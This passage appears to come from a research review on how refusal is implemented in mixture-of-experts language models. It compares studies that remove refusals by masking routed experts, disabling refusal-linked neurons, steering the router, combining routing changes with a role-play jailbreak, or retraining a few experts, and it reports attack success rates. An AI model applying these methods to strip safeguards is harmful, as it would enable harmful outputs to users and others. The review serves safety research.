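The 12 masked experts are 0.2% of Qwen3's 6,144, but they could be up to 3% of the experts that process a given token. Each token passes through 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in total. The same calculation gives upper limits of 3% for Mixtral and DeepSeek and 5% for Qwen1.5. The researchers chose these experts because the router selects them often, so the true shares may be close to those limits. A loss of 20 points or more is still large for so small a part of the computation.

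Masking random experts would show how much refusal drops from damage alone. The June 2025 version of *SAFEx* doesn't report this test, or any test of whether the masked models could still do other tasks. It also reports refusal rates rather than attack success rates (ASRs), so some of the lost refusals may have become gibberish. The closest control is a run that skipped the stability step and selected 15 experts in Qwen3. Masking those lowered refusal by only 7 points, so the number of masked experts can't explain the larger drop. The published version of *SAFEx* keeps the Qwen3 result and adds an attempt to strengthen refusal by fine-tuning the selected experts.

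Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, suppressed the five experts that harmless prompts favoured most. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 of 100 harmful prompts, even though by the usual reasoning these experts should have had little to do with refusal. When he chose five experts by the sensitivity of the router's weights instead of by how often the router selected them, refusals fell from 34 to 22. The work is a course project that compared ten harmful prompts with ten harmless ones, and the unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two experiments, so part of each drop may be chance. But if the result holds up, a fall in refusals after masking is not enough to identify an expert as a safety expert.

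### Masking experts until the model answers

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, included both of the missing tests. They also tried to avoid selecting experts merely because the router uses them often. They paired 390 harmful prompts with harmless ones of nearly the same wording, for example a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. They then trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds apart using only the router's choices. On prompts kept out of its training it was right 93% of the time, averaged over eight models, so the routing does carry information about the request. The researchers ranked the experts by how much they contributed to the classifier's "refusal" verdicts and masked them in growing numbers until the model answered or its output became incoherent.

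The table compares this with masking the same number of random experts. The last column is the share of all the model's routed experts that were masked when the ASR peaked.

| Model | ASR, unmasked | ASR, ranked experts | ASR, random experts | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 11.6% | 76.9% | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.6% | 86.3% | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 14.7% | 81.3% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
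| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.9% | 83.1% | 34.7% | 47.7% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 9.4% | 70.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.3% | 29.4% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 6.9% | 68.4% | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.9% | 67.2% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Average | 7.3% | 70.4% | 16.9% | 19.5% |

The gap between masking ranked experts and masking random ones is large in every model, so general damage explains only a small part of the effect. The control is imperfect, though, because the ranking uses a score summed over all the tokens an expert processes, which favours experts the router selects often. Masking a random expert that the router seldom selects changes very little. A stricter control would have used random experts that process as many tokens as the ranked ones.

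The abstract reports that fewer than 20% of "layer-wise experts" usually have to be masked, a percentage of the experts in all layers together rather than in one layer. In Qwen3, 11.4% comes to about 700 experts, compared with the 12 that Lai and colleagues masked in another version of the model. The two results are compatible, since masking those 12 experts removed only a quarter of the refusals, but hundreds of experts spread over a network are hard to describe as a few.

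Attack success rate also peaked at different levels of masking, with 8.7% of experts masked in Pangu and 47.7% in Mixtral. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each one probably does a wider range of work. In Phi, masking made the output incoherent before it removed most refusals. Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the experts needed for refusal and those needed for language in general.

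The 70.4% average also depends on adjusting the amount of masking for each prompt. Some prompts got a harmful answer with 10% of the experts masked, a harmless one with 15% and nonsense with 20%. Under the adaptive method, a harmful answer at any level counted as a success. When the researchers applied one fixed level of masking to all prompts, the average ASR was never higher than 27.5%, so no single masked model answered 70% of the harmful prompts. The highest fixed level masked about as many experts on average as the adaptive method did, but the ASR was 24.8%. The random experts were also masked adaptively, so repeated attempts do not explain the gap between the two columns.

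Part of this erratic behaviour comes from masking itself. When an expert is masked, the router sends its tokens to the expert with the next highest score, so masking removes one output and adds another. In the earlier four-expert example, masking expert 4 would send the harmful token to experts 1 and 3. The substitute's output can then change the routing in later layers.

To train the classifier, the researchers labelled the harmful prompt in each pair "refusal", but the two prompts also differed in topic (a bomb versus a cake, for example). Since Zhang and colleagues found that routing followed the topic of a request more closely than the response, some of the highly ranked experts may process dangerous subjects without having any special role in refusing. Some prompts in the ASR test also came from the collection used to rank the experts, which may have made the ranking look more general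 than it is.

Masking lowered scores on five language and reasoning benchmarks by about 3 points on average, but some individual scores changed much more. GPT-OSS lost 17.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and gained 19.5 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. These changes nearly cancel in its average. Its RTE score before masking was 56.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the gain probably reflects a problem with the test. Mixtral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 8.8 points on average. Pangu's scores barely fell on any of them, so it provides the best evidence that some experts matter for refusal and little else.

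### Neurons inside the experts

Masking a whole expert disables many neurons and may remove several functions at once. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2026) targeted individual neurons instead. Within the experts that harmful prompts used most, it disabled the neurons that were much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This left the experts in place and did not directly alter the router's scores. The paper shares two authors and all eight models with *Large Language Lobotomy*, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

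The average ASR rose from 7.4% to 64.9%. The disabled neurons made up 2.6% of each targeted layer on average, and never more than 2.9%. The ASR of GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model tested separately, rose from 1.3% to 69.0%.

The selected neurons are a small share of each layer, and the full effect required changing them throughout the network. Disabling them in only the first half of the layers gave an average ASR of 40.8%. When the researchers weakened the neurons instead of disabling them, the ASR was 22.4% with a 35% reduction in activity and 45.0% with a 65% reduction. Refusal seems to depend on the combined output of many such neurons rather than on any single one.

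Wu and colleagues ran two random controls. The first disabled the same number of neurons, chosen at random from all the experts, and the average ASR was 7.8%, almost the same as with no change. The second chose random neurons from the same heavily used experts as the targeted neurons, and the average was 11.8%. This second control accounts for workload, because the targeted and random neurons belong to experts that process the same tokens. It is the best evidence in the three studies that the selected parts are specifically connected to refusal. The evidence was less clear for two models. Disabling random neurons in the heavily used experts raised the ASR from 10.9% to 28.4% in Hunyuan and from 6.1% to 21.1% in Pangu.

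The tests of general ability are less convincing. Average scores on five benchmarks fell by between 2.4 and 6.6 points, which the team describes as no significant drop. But DeepSeek's score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, fell from 75.1% to 51.3%, and Phi's on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 63.9% to 43.1%. Some scores were implausibly low even before the intervention. The unmodified Phi scored 13.0% on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%. Te Lintelo and colleagues measured 76.2% for the same model. This suggests that Phi's answers were in the wrong format. If so, its unchanged score after the intervention is not evidence that its ability survived.

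Wu and colleagues also disabled the neurons they had identified in four models in eight related models, most of which others had trained further for purposes such as mathematics or Italian. The average ASR rose from about 18% to 68%. One related model, trained on code, already answered 88.9% of harmful prompts and hardly changed. In the other seven, the average rose from about 7% to 65%, with final rates ranging from 32.3% in a reasoning version of Qwen3 to 84.0% in a marketing version of GPT-OSS that had previously refused everything. Further training apparently leaves much of the refusal mechanism in the same neurons. This makes it less likely that the selected neurons matter only in one particular model, although the paper reports no random control for the transfer test.

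### Are there dedicated safety experts?

Wu and colleagues call the experts that harmful prompts activate most "safety experts", but they conclude that a dedicated safety expert "may not exist". In GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, the experts that the router selected most for harmful prompts were also often selected for harmless ones. Siddiky found a similar overlap in Mixtral. It took 174 of the model's 256 experts to account for 80% of the routing on harmful prompts, and 176 to do so on harmless prompts.

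The whole-expert masking results in *GateBreaker* are consistent with this. When the researchers removed experts in GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, starting with those used most on harmful prompts, the ASR rose quickly. Starting with the least-used experts had little effect and sometimes lowered the ASR, perhaps because the router then sent more tokens to the heavily used ones. But the experts used most on harmful prompts are heavily used on all prompts, and the models produced nonsense once the researchers had removed enough of them. This test therefore can't distinguish experts that matter for refusal from experts that matter for any coherent answer. Comparing neurons within the same experts can, so the neuron-level result is stronger evidence.

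These neurons are also spread over many experts. When the researchers looked for them only in the most-used experts of each layer, the average ASR was 37.0%. Searching twice as many experts raised it to 51.3%, and three times as many to 64.9%. In Mixtral, the widest search covered most of the experts in every layer. The team also applied *SAFEx* to all eight models and reached an average ASR of 29.9%, ranging from 6.4% in GPT-OSS to 48.8% in Mixtral. A short list of whole experts therefore captures some of what refusal depends on, but almost none of it in GPT-OSS.

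Some of the refusal mechanism lies in shared experts, which process every token and work much like the MLP of a dense model. This further weakens the case that refusal is concentrated through routing. Four of the eight models have shared experts. In these models, disabling the selected neurons gave an average ASR of 36.6% when done only in the shared experts, 38.8% when done only in the routed experts, and 65.3% when done in both. The shared experts had the larger effect in Pangu and Qwen1.5, while the routed experts had the larger effect in Hunyuan and DeepSeek. Disabling neurons in DeepSeek's shared experts even lowered its ASR from 22.0% to 14.1%.

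Dense models can also lose their refusals through small changes. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies that raised the ASR sharply by removing safety-related neurons from dense models, and Arditi and colleagues found that one direction among thousands was enough to control refusal in the chat models they tested. Lai and colleagues compared the two designs using jailbreak prompts rather than masking. The jailbreaks lowered refusal by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 in the dense Qwen3-32B. The dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so the gap may be unrelated to experts. A better comparison would disable the same share of neurons, selected in the same way, in a dense model and an MoE model of similar ability. None of the three studies did this, so they cannot show that MoE models concentrate refusal more than dense ones do.

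## Can refusal be changed by routing tokens differently?

An experimenter can make a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model refuse more or less often by changing which experts process each token, without changing any weights. Routing interventions can add experts as well as remove them, whereas the masking studies only removed them, so experimenters can test whether the same experts can both raise and lower refusal. In several models they can, though the increase is usually weaker than the decrease. It is less certain how much of the decrease reflects real control, because a re-test of two well-known methods found that most of their apparent successes were garbled, vague or off-topic answers.

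### Ten experts in DeepSeek-R1

Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, made an early attempt to change refusal through routing in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model with 58 MoE layers. Each layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed ones. The researchers asked the model 756 questions of the form "What happened [time] [place]?", combining dates since 1980 with places such as Beijing, London and the Berlin Wall. The model refused some questions, answered others at once, and reasoned at length before answering the rest. The researchers compared how often the router selected each expert on refused questions and on all the others, then picked the ten experts with the largest difference.

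Whenever the router selected one of these ten experts, the researchers set its weight to zero and scaled up the weights of the other selected experts, without adding a replacement. This makes the result easier to interpret than those of te Lintelo's masking experiments, in which removing one expert also brought in another.

The ten experts are 0.07% of the model's 14,848 routed experts. When the researchers switched them off, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 40% of the template questions it had refused, compared with about 9% when they switched off ten random experts. On a separate set of 1,360 prompts about sensitive topics, switching off the ten experts turned 52% of refusals into answers and 1.3% of answers into refusals. The random control covers only the template questions, so there is no random baseline for the 52%.

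Forcing the ten experts into use on every token had a smaller, opposite effect. The model refused about 10% of the questions it had previously answered at once, and 3.6% of those it had reasoned about. In dense models, by contrast, it is easier to cause refusals by adding a refusal direction than to prevent them by removing it. This may be because a steering vector is the same for every token, while an expert's output depends on its input, so an expert that helps to produce a refusal on one question may produce unrelated output on another.

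These refusals were mostly about politics, including events in China, rather than requests for dangerous help. Joad and colleagues found that dense models have partly different directions for different kinds of refusal, so the ten experts may matter less for harmful requests. Reversing a refusal also did not always produce a useful answer. In the paper's example, when asked what had happened "yesterday" at the Berlin Wall, the altered model described the wall's fall in 1989.

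The intervention did not seem to harm the model's general performance. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, scores rose in five of the seven categories reported, and the coding score rose from 7.44 to 8.56 out of 10. The coding gain is probably noise, since each category has about ten tasks, but the results make severe damage unlikely.

### Comparing refusals with harmful answers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, tested both directions on harmful requests in six models. Their method, SteerMoE, begins with pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same harmful request, but one continues with a refusal and the other with a harmful answer. The researchers ran each model over both texts and counted how often the router selected each expert during the response. An expert's score is the difference between the two rates:

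$$\Delta_e = \frac{\text{refusal tokens sent to } e}{\text{all refusal tokens}} - \frac{\text{answer tokens sent to } e}{\text{all answer tokens}}$$

If an expert processes 400 of 1,000 refusal tokens and 150 of 1,000 answer tokens, its score is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The refusal and the answer follow the same request, so the comparison controls for topic better than pairing a question about a bomb with one about a cake.

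It controls less well for wording, because the refusals came from a list of 12 stock sentences while the harmful answers varied. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with refusals. Some of these experts may therefore help phrase an apology when the model is already going to refuse.

The score also favours experts that process many tokens. Fayyaz and colleagues chose a difference over a ratio because a ratio can be large for an expert that the router rarely selects. That is sensible for finding experts with a measurable effect, but losing heavily used experts also harms the model most.

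The researchers steered each model by moving chosen experts to the top (promotion) or bottom (suppression) of the router's ranking on every token. Promoting 5 to 20 experts was enough to make models safer. Making them less safe usually meant suppressing many more: 100 of 4,608 in GPT-OSS 120B, 125 of 1,024 in OLMoE and 480 of 6,144 in Qwen3. Promoting an expert disrupts a model more than suppressing one, because it forces every token through an expert that may not suit it. In Qwen3, fluency fell much sooner under promotion than under suppression.

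A safety classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. The abstract reports that steering raised safety by up to 20% and lowered it by 41%, both in percentage points. The gain, the largest in any model and test, came from Qwen3 under a role-play jailbreak, where the share of safe responses rose from 7% to 27%. The loss, the largest that steering caused without a jailbreak prompt, came from Mixtral on a set of plainly worded malicious requests, where the share fell from 66% to 25%. Most of the other models already responded safely to nearly every direct request, which left little room for improvement. They were also harder to make unsafe. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, still gave safe responses to at least 80% of direct requests on each benchmark after steering.

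Fayyaz and colleagues checked whether making a model safer also made it refuse harmless requests. They used 100 harmless instructions containing verbs that could sound harmful, such as "How to capture precious moments?", and every model answered all of them in every condition. This is encouraging, but the researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miss many of them, and a test on which every model scores 100% can't reveal small differences.

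### Steering combined with a jailbreak prompt

The most striking result came from combining the steering with a jailbreak, a published role-play prompt. The table shows the share of safe responses to 50 harmful requests with the jailbreak, the steering, or both.

| Model | Role-play prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 96% | 94% | 0% |
| OLMoE | 100% | 88% | 36% |
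| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2% | 60% | 2% |

In GPT-OSS 120B, the prompt alone had no effect and the steering alone had a small one, but together they removed every safe response. One simple explanation is that the model refuses only when an internal signal is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a harmful request produces a signal of 10. If the prompt and the steering each subtract 4, either one alone leaves 6 and the model still refuses, but both together leave 2 and it answers. An intervention can therefore weaken the signal considerably before the refusal rate starts to fall.

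The experiment doesn't establish Fayyaz and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that the router treats safety as a separate task and assigns it a small network of experts. Anything that weakened refusal, including general damage to the model, could combine with a jailbreak in the same way. The September 2025 version of the paper reports no control with random experts. In Qwen3, the role-play prompt was already almost fully effective, so that model's results provide no evidence about the combination.

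The check for whether steering damaged the models was also limited. Another language model rated the fluency of the steered models' responses, and the ratings stayed close to the maximum. But it rated only responses to harmless prompts, and it was told to ignore whether they were accurate or did what the user had asked. A steered model could score well on this test and still give useless answers to the harmful requests.

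### Unsafe routes

SteerMoE scores experts one at a time, although each token passes through a combination of them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study these combinations in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*. They define an unsafe route as a routing configuration that turns a safe output into a harmful one.

Suppose a hypothetical model has three layers and uses one expert per layer. On a harmful request, the router selects experts 2, 1 and 4 in order, and the model refuses. If selecting expert 3 instead in the middle layer makes the model answer, then 2–3–4 is an unsafe route for that request. Expert 3 is not necessarily an "unsafe expert", because the model might still refuse if the router selected a different expert in the first layer.

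The paper also introduces a router safety importance score, which measures how critical each layer's router is to safety. In the invented model, the middle layer's router would score high if changing its selections often turned refusals into answers. An experimenter can concentrate on the few layers whose routers score highest, without first finding experts devoted to refusal.

Finding an unsafe route doesn't show that the model would ever take it by itself. Each layer allows so many combinations of experts that a search could find routes the model would never use unaided. An unsafe route matters most to someone who can alter the model's routing directly. It would matter to ordinary users only if some prompt could make the model take it.

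### Learning which routing goes with which behaviour

Three of the researchers who had masked experts until models answered harmful prompts later used routing to strengthen safe behaviour as well. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to predict a model's behaviour from the router's token-by-token scores for all the experts, including those it did not select. They then searched for a small set of score changes that would alter the prediction, and applied them to the language model while it processed the prompt.

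The intervention changes the router's scores by fixed amounts, so it can add or remove an expert only if that expert's score was already close to the cut-off. It can therefore affect some prompts while having little effect on others.

The researchers tried three goals: making a model resist jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several messages, answer adult-content requests that it normally refuses, or stop giving personal opinions on politics. The table gives averages across the models tested for each goal.

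| Goal | Models | Success before | Success after | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist multi-message jailbreaks | 7 | 52.5% | 83.9% | Refusals of harmless requests up 3.3 points |
| Answer adult-content requests | 4 | 52.6% | 82.0% | Harmful answers to other requests up 2.7 points |
| Take no political position | 4 | 31.8% | 75.4% | Non-political questions declined up 2.5 points |

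The last two goals cover only four models each because each of the others already behaved the same way every time. The recurrent network learns by comparing examples of both behaviours, so the method can strengthen an existing tendency but cannot learn from a model that always refuses or never does. The effect also varied between models. The share of political questions on which Mixtral took no position rose from 46.4% to 63.6%, while Qwen3's rose from 20.2% to 84.3%.

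te Lintelo and colleagues kept the side effects small partly by design. When they chose the strength of the intervention, they rejected any setting that increased unwanted behaviour by more than five points on a separate set of prompts. The limit held on the final test prompts too. The cost to general ability was an average of 3.8 points across tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with the largest losses usually in instruction following.

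Unlike the SteerMoE evaluation, this one counted incoherent responses as failures for all three goals, so a broken model could not score well. It also included controls that applied the same changes to other experts. In Qwen3, the intervention raised the share of adult-content requests answered from 33.2% to 67.1%. Applying the changes to random experts within the same layers gave 32.5%, and scattering them across all layers gave 25.4%, so the amount of disturbance can't explain the increase.

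For political opinions, the choice of layer accounted for part of the effect, and the exact experts mattered less than in the other two tasks. Phi took no position on 34.3% of the questions before the intervention and 78.1% after it. Applying the changes to random experts in the same layers still raised the rate to 58.9%.

Predicting a behaviour from routing was also much easier than controlling it. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before training the recurrent network, its accuracy fell by at most 8 points, but the success of the resulting interventions fell by 17 to 50 points.

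The changes worked only within a limited range of strengths. For jailbreak defence in Qwen3, one setting produced safe responses in 89.2% of conversations, but the next stronger setting tested produced them in only 23.1%, about half the unmodified model's rate. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that large changes force experts in or out on nearly every token, making the intervention as rigid as SteerMoE.

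A conversation counted as a success if every response was safe and coherent, so the steered models could succeed without refusing, and they often gave harmless information about the topic instead. In the training examples, the refused prompts were single direct requests and the successful jailbreaks were conversations, so the network could have learned to recognise the form of a conversation along with the model's response to harm. The intervention still worked on a different collection of jailbreak conversations. It also helped against an attacking language model that had information about the defence and adapted its messages. In three models, the share of harmful objectives resisted rose from 30.7% to 74.3%.

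te Lintelo and colleagues also ran SteerMoE on the same multi-message jailbreaks. Its average success rate was 58.4%, only 6 points above the unmodified models, and in GPT-OSS 20B it was slightly below. When they kept their own choice of experts but forced them in or out as SteerMoE does, the rate was 69.0%. Both the choice of experts and the gentler adjustment therefore seem to contribute to the 83.9%. The comparison favours their method in one respect, since Fayyaz and colleagues built SteerMoE from single requests and responses, not long conversations.

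### Requiring the answers to make sense

A response labelled harmful is not necessarily a usable answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*RASET*, 2026) re-tested SteerMoE and the expert masking from *SAFEx*, which disables experts that models use heavily on plain harmful prompts but not on jailbroken ones. They used five models and counted successes in three ways. The loosest count included every response that a classifier labelled harmful. The next excluded empty, repetitive or garbled text. The strictest also required a score of at least 4 out of 5 from GPT-4o for staying on topic and giving specific information.

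The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) under each count and the loss on MMLU. RASET, the researchers' own method, retrains a few experts, so it does change the weights.

| Method | ASR, any harmful response | ASR, readable | ASR, readable and specific | MMLU loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% | 10.9 |
| SAFEx masking | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 24.5 |
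| RASET | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% | 7.5 |

Under the strictest count, SteerMoE kept 27% of its original successes and SAFEx masking kept 23%. Part of that loss comes from the criterion itself, since even RASET kept only 64%. The middle column is more informative, because removing unreadable text eliminated 44% of SteerMoE's successes and 57% of SAFEx masking's, but only 6% of RASET's.

An intervention can lower refusal by weakening whatever makes the model refuse, or by damaging the model so badly that it produces neither a proper refusal nor a proper answer. The re-test suggests that such damage accounts for a large part of the SteerMoE and SAFEx results, and the MMLU losses are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found that routing depends more on topic than on refusal, so they attribute the damage to sending tokens to experts unsuited to the topic.

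The re-test of SAFEx measured general ability, which the June 2025 version of the paper did not. Qwen3's MMLU score fell from 78.4% to 53.6%. Lai and colleagues had masked only 12 of the model's 6,144 experts, so if the re-test masked a similar number, those experts must contribute heavily to abilities unrelated to refusal.

The stricter count seems to be a better measure of success. Three of the researchers labelled 150 responses by hand, and the stricter count matched their majority verdict 94.7% of the time. A looser count, which required only a harmful label and readable text, matched it 76.7% of the time and wrongly counted 34 responses as successes. But the sample was small, and the people who labelled it had also designed the measure.

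Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, RASET, so they had a reason to want the older methods to do badly. They tuned important RASET settings with a systematic search but ran the other methods at their defaults. A gentler version of SteerMoE might have produced fewer unsafe responses and a larger share of coherent ones.

The original SteerMoE results make this more likely. In Fayyaz and colleagues' tests, OLMoE gave unsafe responses to 12% of direct requests and Phi to 6%. By the loosest count in the re-test, the rates were 64.5% for OLMoE and 28.5% for Phi. The two papers used different prompts and classifiers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the re-test steered the models harder. If so, the near-perfect fluency reported in the original paper and the garbled text reported in the re-test may both be accurate.

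Even under the strictest count, SteerMoE produced harmful responses to 12.9% of the prompts. That is at least four times the rate without steering, since the unmodified models gave harmful responses of any quality to only 3.1%. Changing the routing alone can therefore produce specific harmful answers that a model would otherwise have refused to give, but it failed to do so for most requests in this test.

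## Does the router decide whether the model refuses?

Forcing tokens through different experts can make a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model refuse or answer, but routing may not normally determine whether it refuses. Without this intervention, a refusal could result from which experts the router selected or from what those experts computed. The evidence so far suggests that routing mostly follows the topic of a request, and that a model can stop refusing while its routing stays the same. However, the usual measurements average over so many tokens and layers that they might miss it if a few routing choices affect refusal.

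Fayyaz and colleagues interpreted their SteerMoE results to mean that the router gives certain experts higher scores on harmful requests, and that those experts produce the refusal. This view is the usual reason researchers look for safety experts among those that harmful prompts use most. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, the paper that introduced RASET, they argue that the router selects experts suited to the topic, so a request for help with hacking goes to much the same experts as a question about computer security. On their account, those experts then compute the refusal internally.

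### Two ways to produce the same signal

Both views predict a refusal direction in the residual stream, so finding one doesn't settle the dispute. What an expert adds to the stream is its output multiplied by the router's weight, which is zero when the router doesn't select it. Let $w_H$ and $o_H$ be an expert's average weight and output on harmful prompts, and $w_L$ and $o_L$ the same averages on harmless ones. If weight and output vary independently within each set of prompts, the difference in the expert's contribution has two parts:

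$$w_H o_H - w_L o_L = \underbrace{(w_H - w_L)\,\frac{o_H + o_L}{2}}_{\text{change in routing}} + \underbrace{\frac{w_H + w_L}{2}\,(o_H - o_L)}_{\text{change inside the expert}}$$

In the earlier four-expert example, the layer contributed 0.39 to refusal on the harmless token and 1.57 on the harmful one. Each expert gave the same output for both tokens, so the whole increase of 1.18 came from routing. The router could instead select experts 1 and 2 for both tokens, with the same weights, while expert 1's output scores 0.6 along the refusal direction on the harmless token and 2.44 on the harmful one. The contribution would then rise by expert 1's weight times the change in its score, 0.644 × 1.84, which is also 1.18. Later layers would receive the same refusal signal in both cases.

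### Measuring how much routing changes

Zhang and colleagues compared routing in two ways. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a distance between two probability distributions. If $P_e$ and $Q_e$ are the probabilities that the router gives expert $e$ for tokens at the same position in two texts, and $M_e$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e P_e \log_2\frac{P_e}{M_e} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_e Q_e \log_2\frac{Q_e}{M_e}.$$

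The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no expert in common. The researchers averaged it over tokens and layers. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the group later published a value too high for natural logarithms, which suggests base 2.

The second measure is expert overlap. For each text, the researchers added up the router's weights over all tokens and listed the eight experts with the largest totals in each layer. The overlap between two texts is the number of experts on both lists, averaged over layers, so 8 means the lists are identical.

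A token can go to different experts even when the JSD is low. In the four-expert example, the two sets of weights have a JSD of only 0.13, but the router replaces one of its two selected experts and the contribution to refusal quadruples.

### Refusing and complying with the same request

The first of three probes (comparisons, not classifiers) compares refusals with compliant answers, a test that also appears in *RARE*. The table reports the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) as well as the overlap, and both measure routing only over the response.

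| Model | Overlap, refusal and answer to one request | Overlap, refusals of two requests | JSD, refusal and answer to one request | JSD, refusals of two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

Like the overlap, the JSD shows that the request affected the routing more than the response did. In GPT-OSS, an overlap of 7.92 means that the lists had different experts in only about 2 of their 192 places (8 in each of 24 layers). The same calculation gives about 39 of 384 places in Qwen3. Lai and colleagues masked only 12 experts in another version of Qwen3, so those 39 differences could easily include experts tied to refusal.

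This probe also can't detect whether routing at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, made the model inclined to refuse. Both texts start with the same request, so the model routes the request identically in both, and the experimenters supply everything after it. The comparison only tests whether writing a refusal uses different experts from writing an answer.

Other evidence suggests that the end of the prompt and the start of the answer matter most. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) ran nine MoE models with fewer experts per token, a common way to make them faster. This made three of them answer significantly more harmful requests under a jailbreak prompt that told them not to refuse. The increase shrank to at most 0.9 percentage points when the models used the full number of experts for the prompt and the first generated token. Zhang and colleagues'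 first probe leaves out the prompt and averages the first generated token with all later ones.

### Changing the refusal or the intent, but not the topic

For the second probe, the researchers put a fixed instruction in front of harmless coding and translation requests to induce a refusal. For the third, they compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites on a similar topic. For example, a request for instructions to steal someone's identity became one for instructions to get a legal identity. Zhang and colleagues, largely the same group, repeated these comparisons in the RARE paper and added the last two rows of the table.

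| Comparison | JSD |
|---|---|
| Coding requests, with and without the refusal instruction | 0.0098 |
| Translation requests, with and without the refusal instruction | 0.0346 |
| Coding and translation requests, both with the instruction | 0.3379 |
| Harmful requests and their harmless rewrites | 0.1006 |
| Random pairs of harmful requests | 0.2362 |
| Random pairs of harmless rewrites | 0.2282 |
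| Coding requests and harmful requests | 0.5217 |
| Translation requests and harmful requests | 0.7072 |

The refusal instruction barely changed the routing. Coding requests with and without it shared 7.04 of eight experts, and translation requests shared 7.68, while coding and translation requests shared only 2.93 with each other. But the translation requests came from a Cherokee–English collection, so this comparison changes the language and format of the text as well as its topic. The measurement also covered only the tokens of the original request, which were the same with and without the instruction, so it could not detect a routing change at the point where the model begins its reply.

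The third probe tests the disputed question most directly, because it changes the intent of a request and keeps most of the wording. The JSD between a harmful request and its rewrite was less than half of that between two random requests, so intent alone had a smaller effect than a change of subject. The JSD was still well above zero, but some of it must come from the replaced words, since a different word can go to different experts whether or not it is harmful. Comparing two harmless requests that differ by the same number of words would show how much, but the researchers didn't include that control.

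The pairs are also imperfect. In some of the seven the paper lists, the topic changes too. For example, deceiving one's boss became getting a good job. In others, the harmful request is mild enough that a model might answer it, such as a request for ways to destroy a family's happiness. The researchers grouped the requests by intent, not by whether the model refused them, so the result is better evidence about harm than about refusal.

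### What an average can hide

The small distances are compatible with the success of the classifier that te Lintelo and colleagues trained on routing alone, which could usually distinguish harmful prompts from similarly worded harmless ones. Suppose a model has 48 layers and each prompt has 20 tokens, which gives 960 routing choices to compare. If the router changed its selection at just one of them, the same one for every harmful prompt, the average JSD would be at most 1/960, or about 0.001, but a classifier could still identify every harmful prompt from that choice.

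A single choice of that kind could determine whether the model refuses, or it could reflect a word in the prompt. As te Lintelo and colleagues warn, if every malicious prompt began with "How can I" and the harmless ones did not, an analysis would wrongly link the experts that process those words to refusal. Their pairs remove this problem for shared phrases, but the word that makes a prompt harmful still differs within each pair. The classifier therefore shows that routing contains information about the request, and the JSD shows that most of the routing doesn't depend on intent, but neither shows which choices affect refusal.

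### Removing refusals without redirecting tokens

Zhang and colleagues also retrained five selected experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The model then gave readable and specific harmful answers to 61.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 8.2% when they retrained five random experts. The routing stayed broadly similar. This supports the view that refusal depends on what happens inside the experts, but two complications weaken it.

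First, routing changed most on the prompts where behaviour changed. The researchers kept the router's weights fixed, but retrained experts produce different outputs, which affect the router's scores in later layers. The lists of the eight most-used experts before and after retraining shared 7.03 experts on coding requests and 7.10 on translation requests, but only 5.66 on harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the route as largely preserved, which is fair compared with the 2.93 experts shared by coding and translation requests. But in their first probe, refusals of two unrelated requests shared between 5.34 and 6.71 experts. By that standard, retraining changed the routing of harmful prompts about as much as switching to a different request would have. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers prompts and the other covers responses, but the new routing may have caused some of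 the lost refusals.

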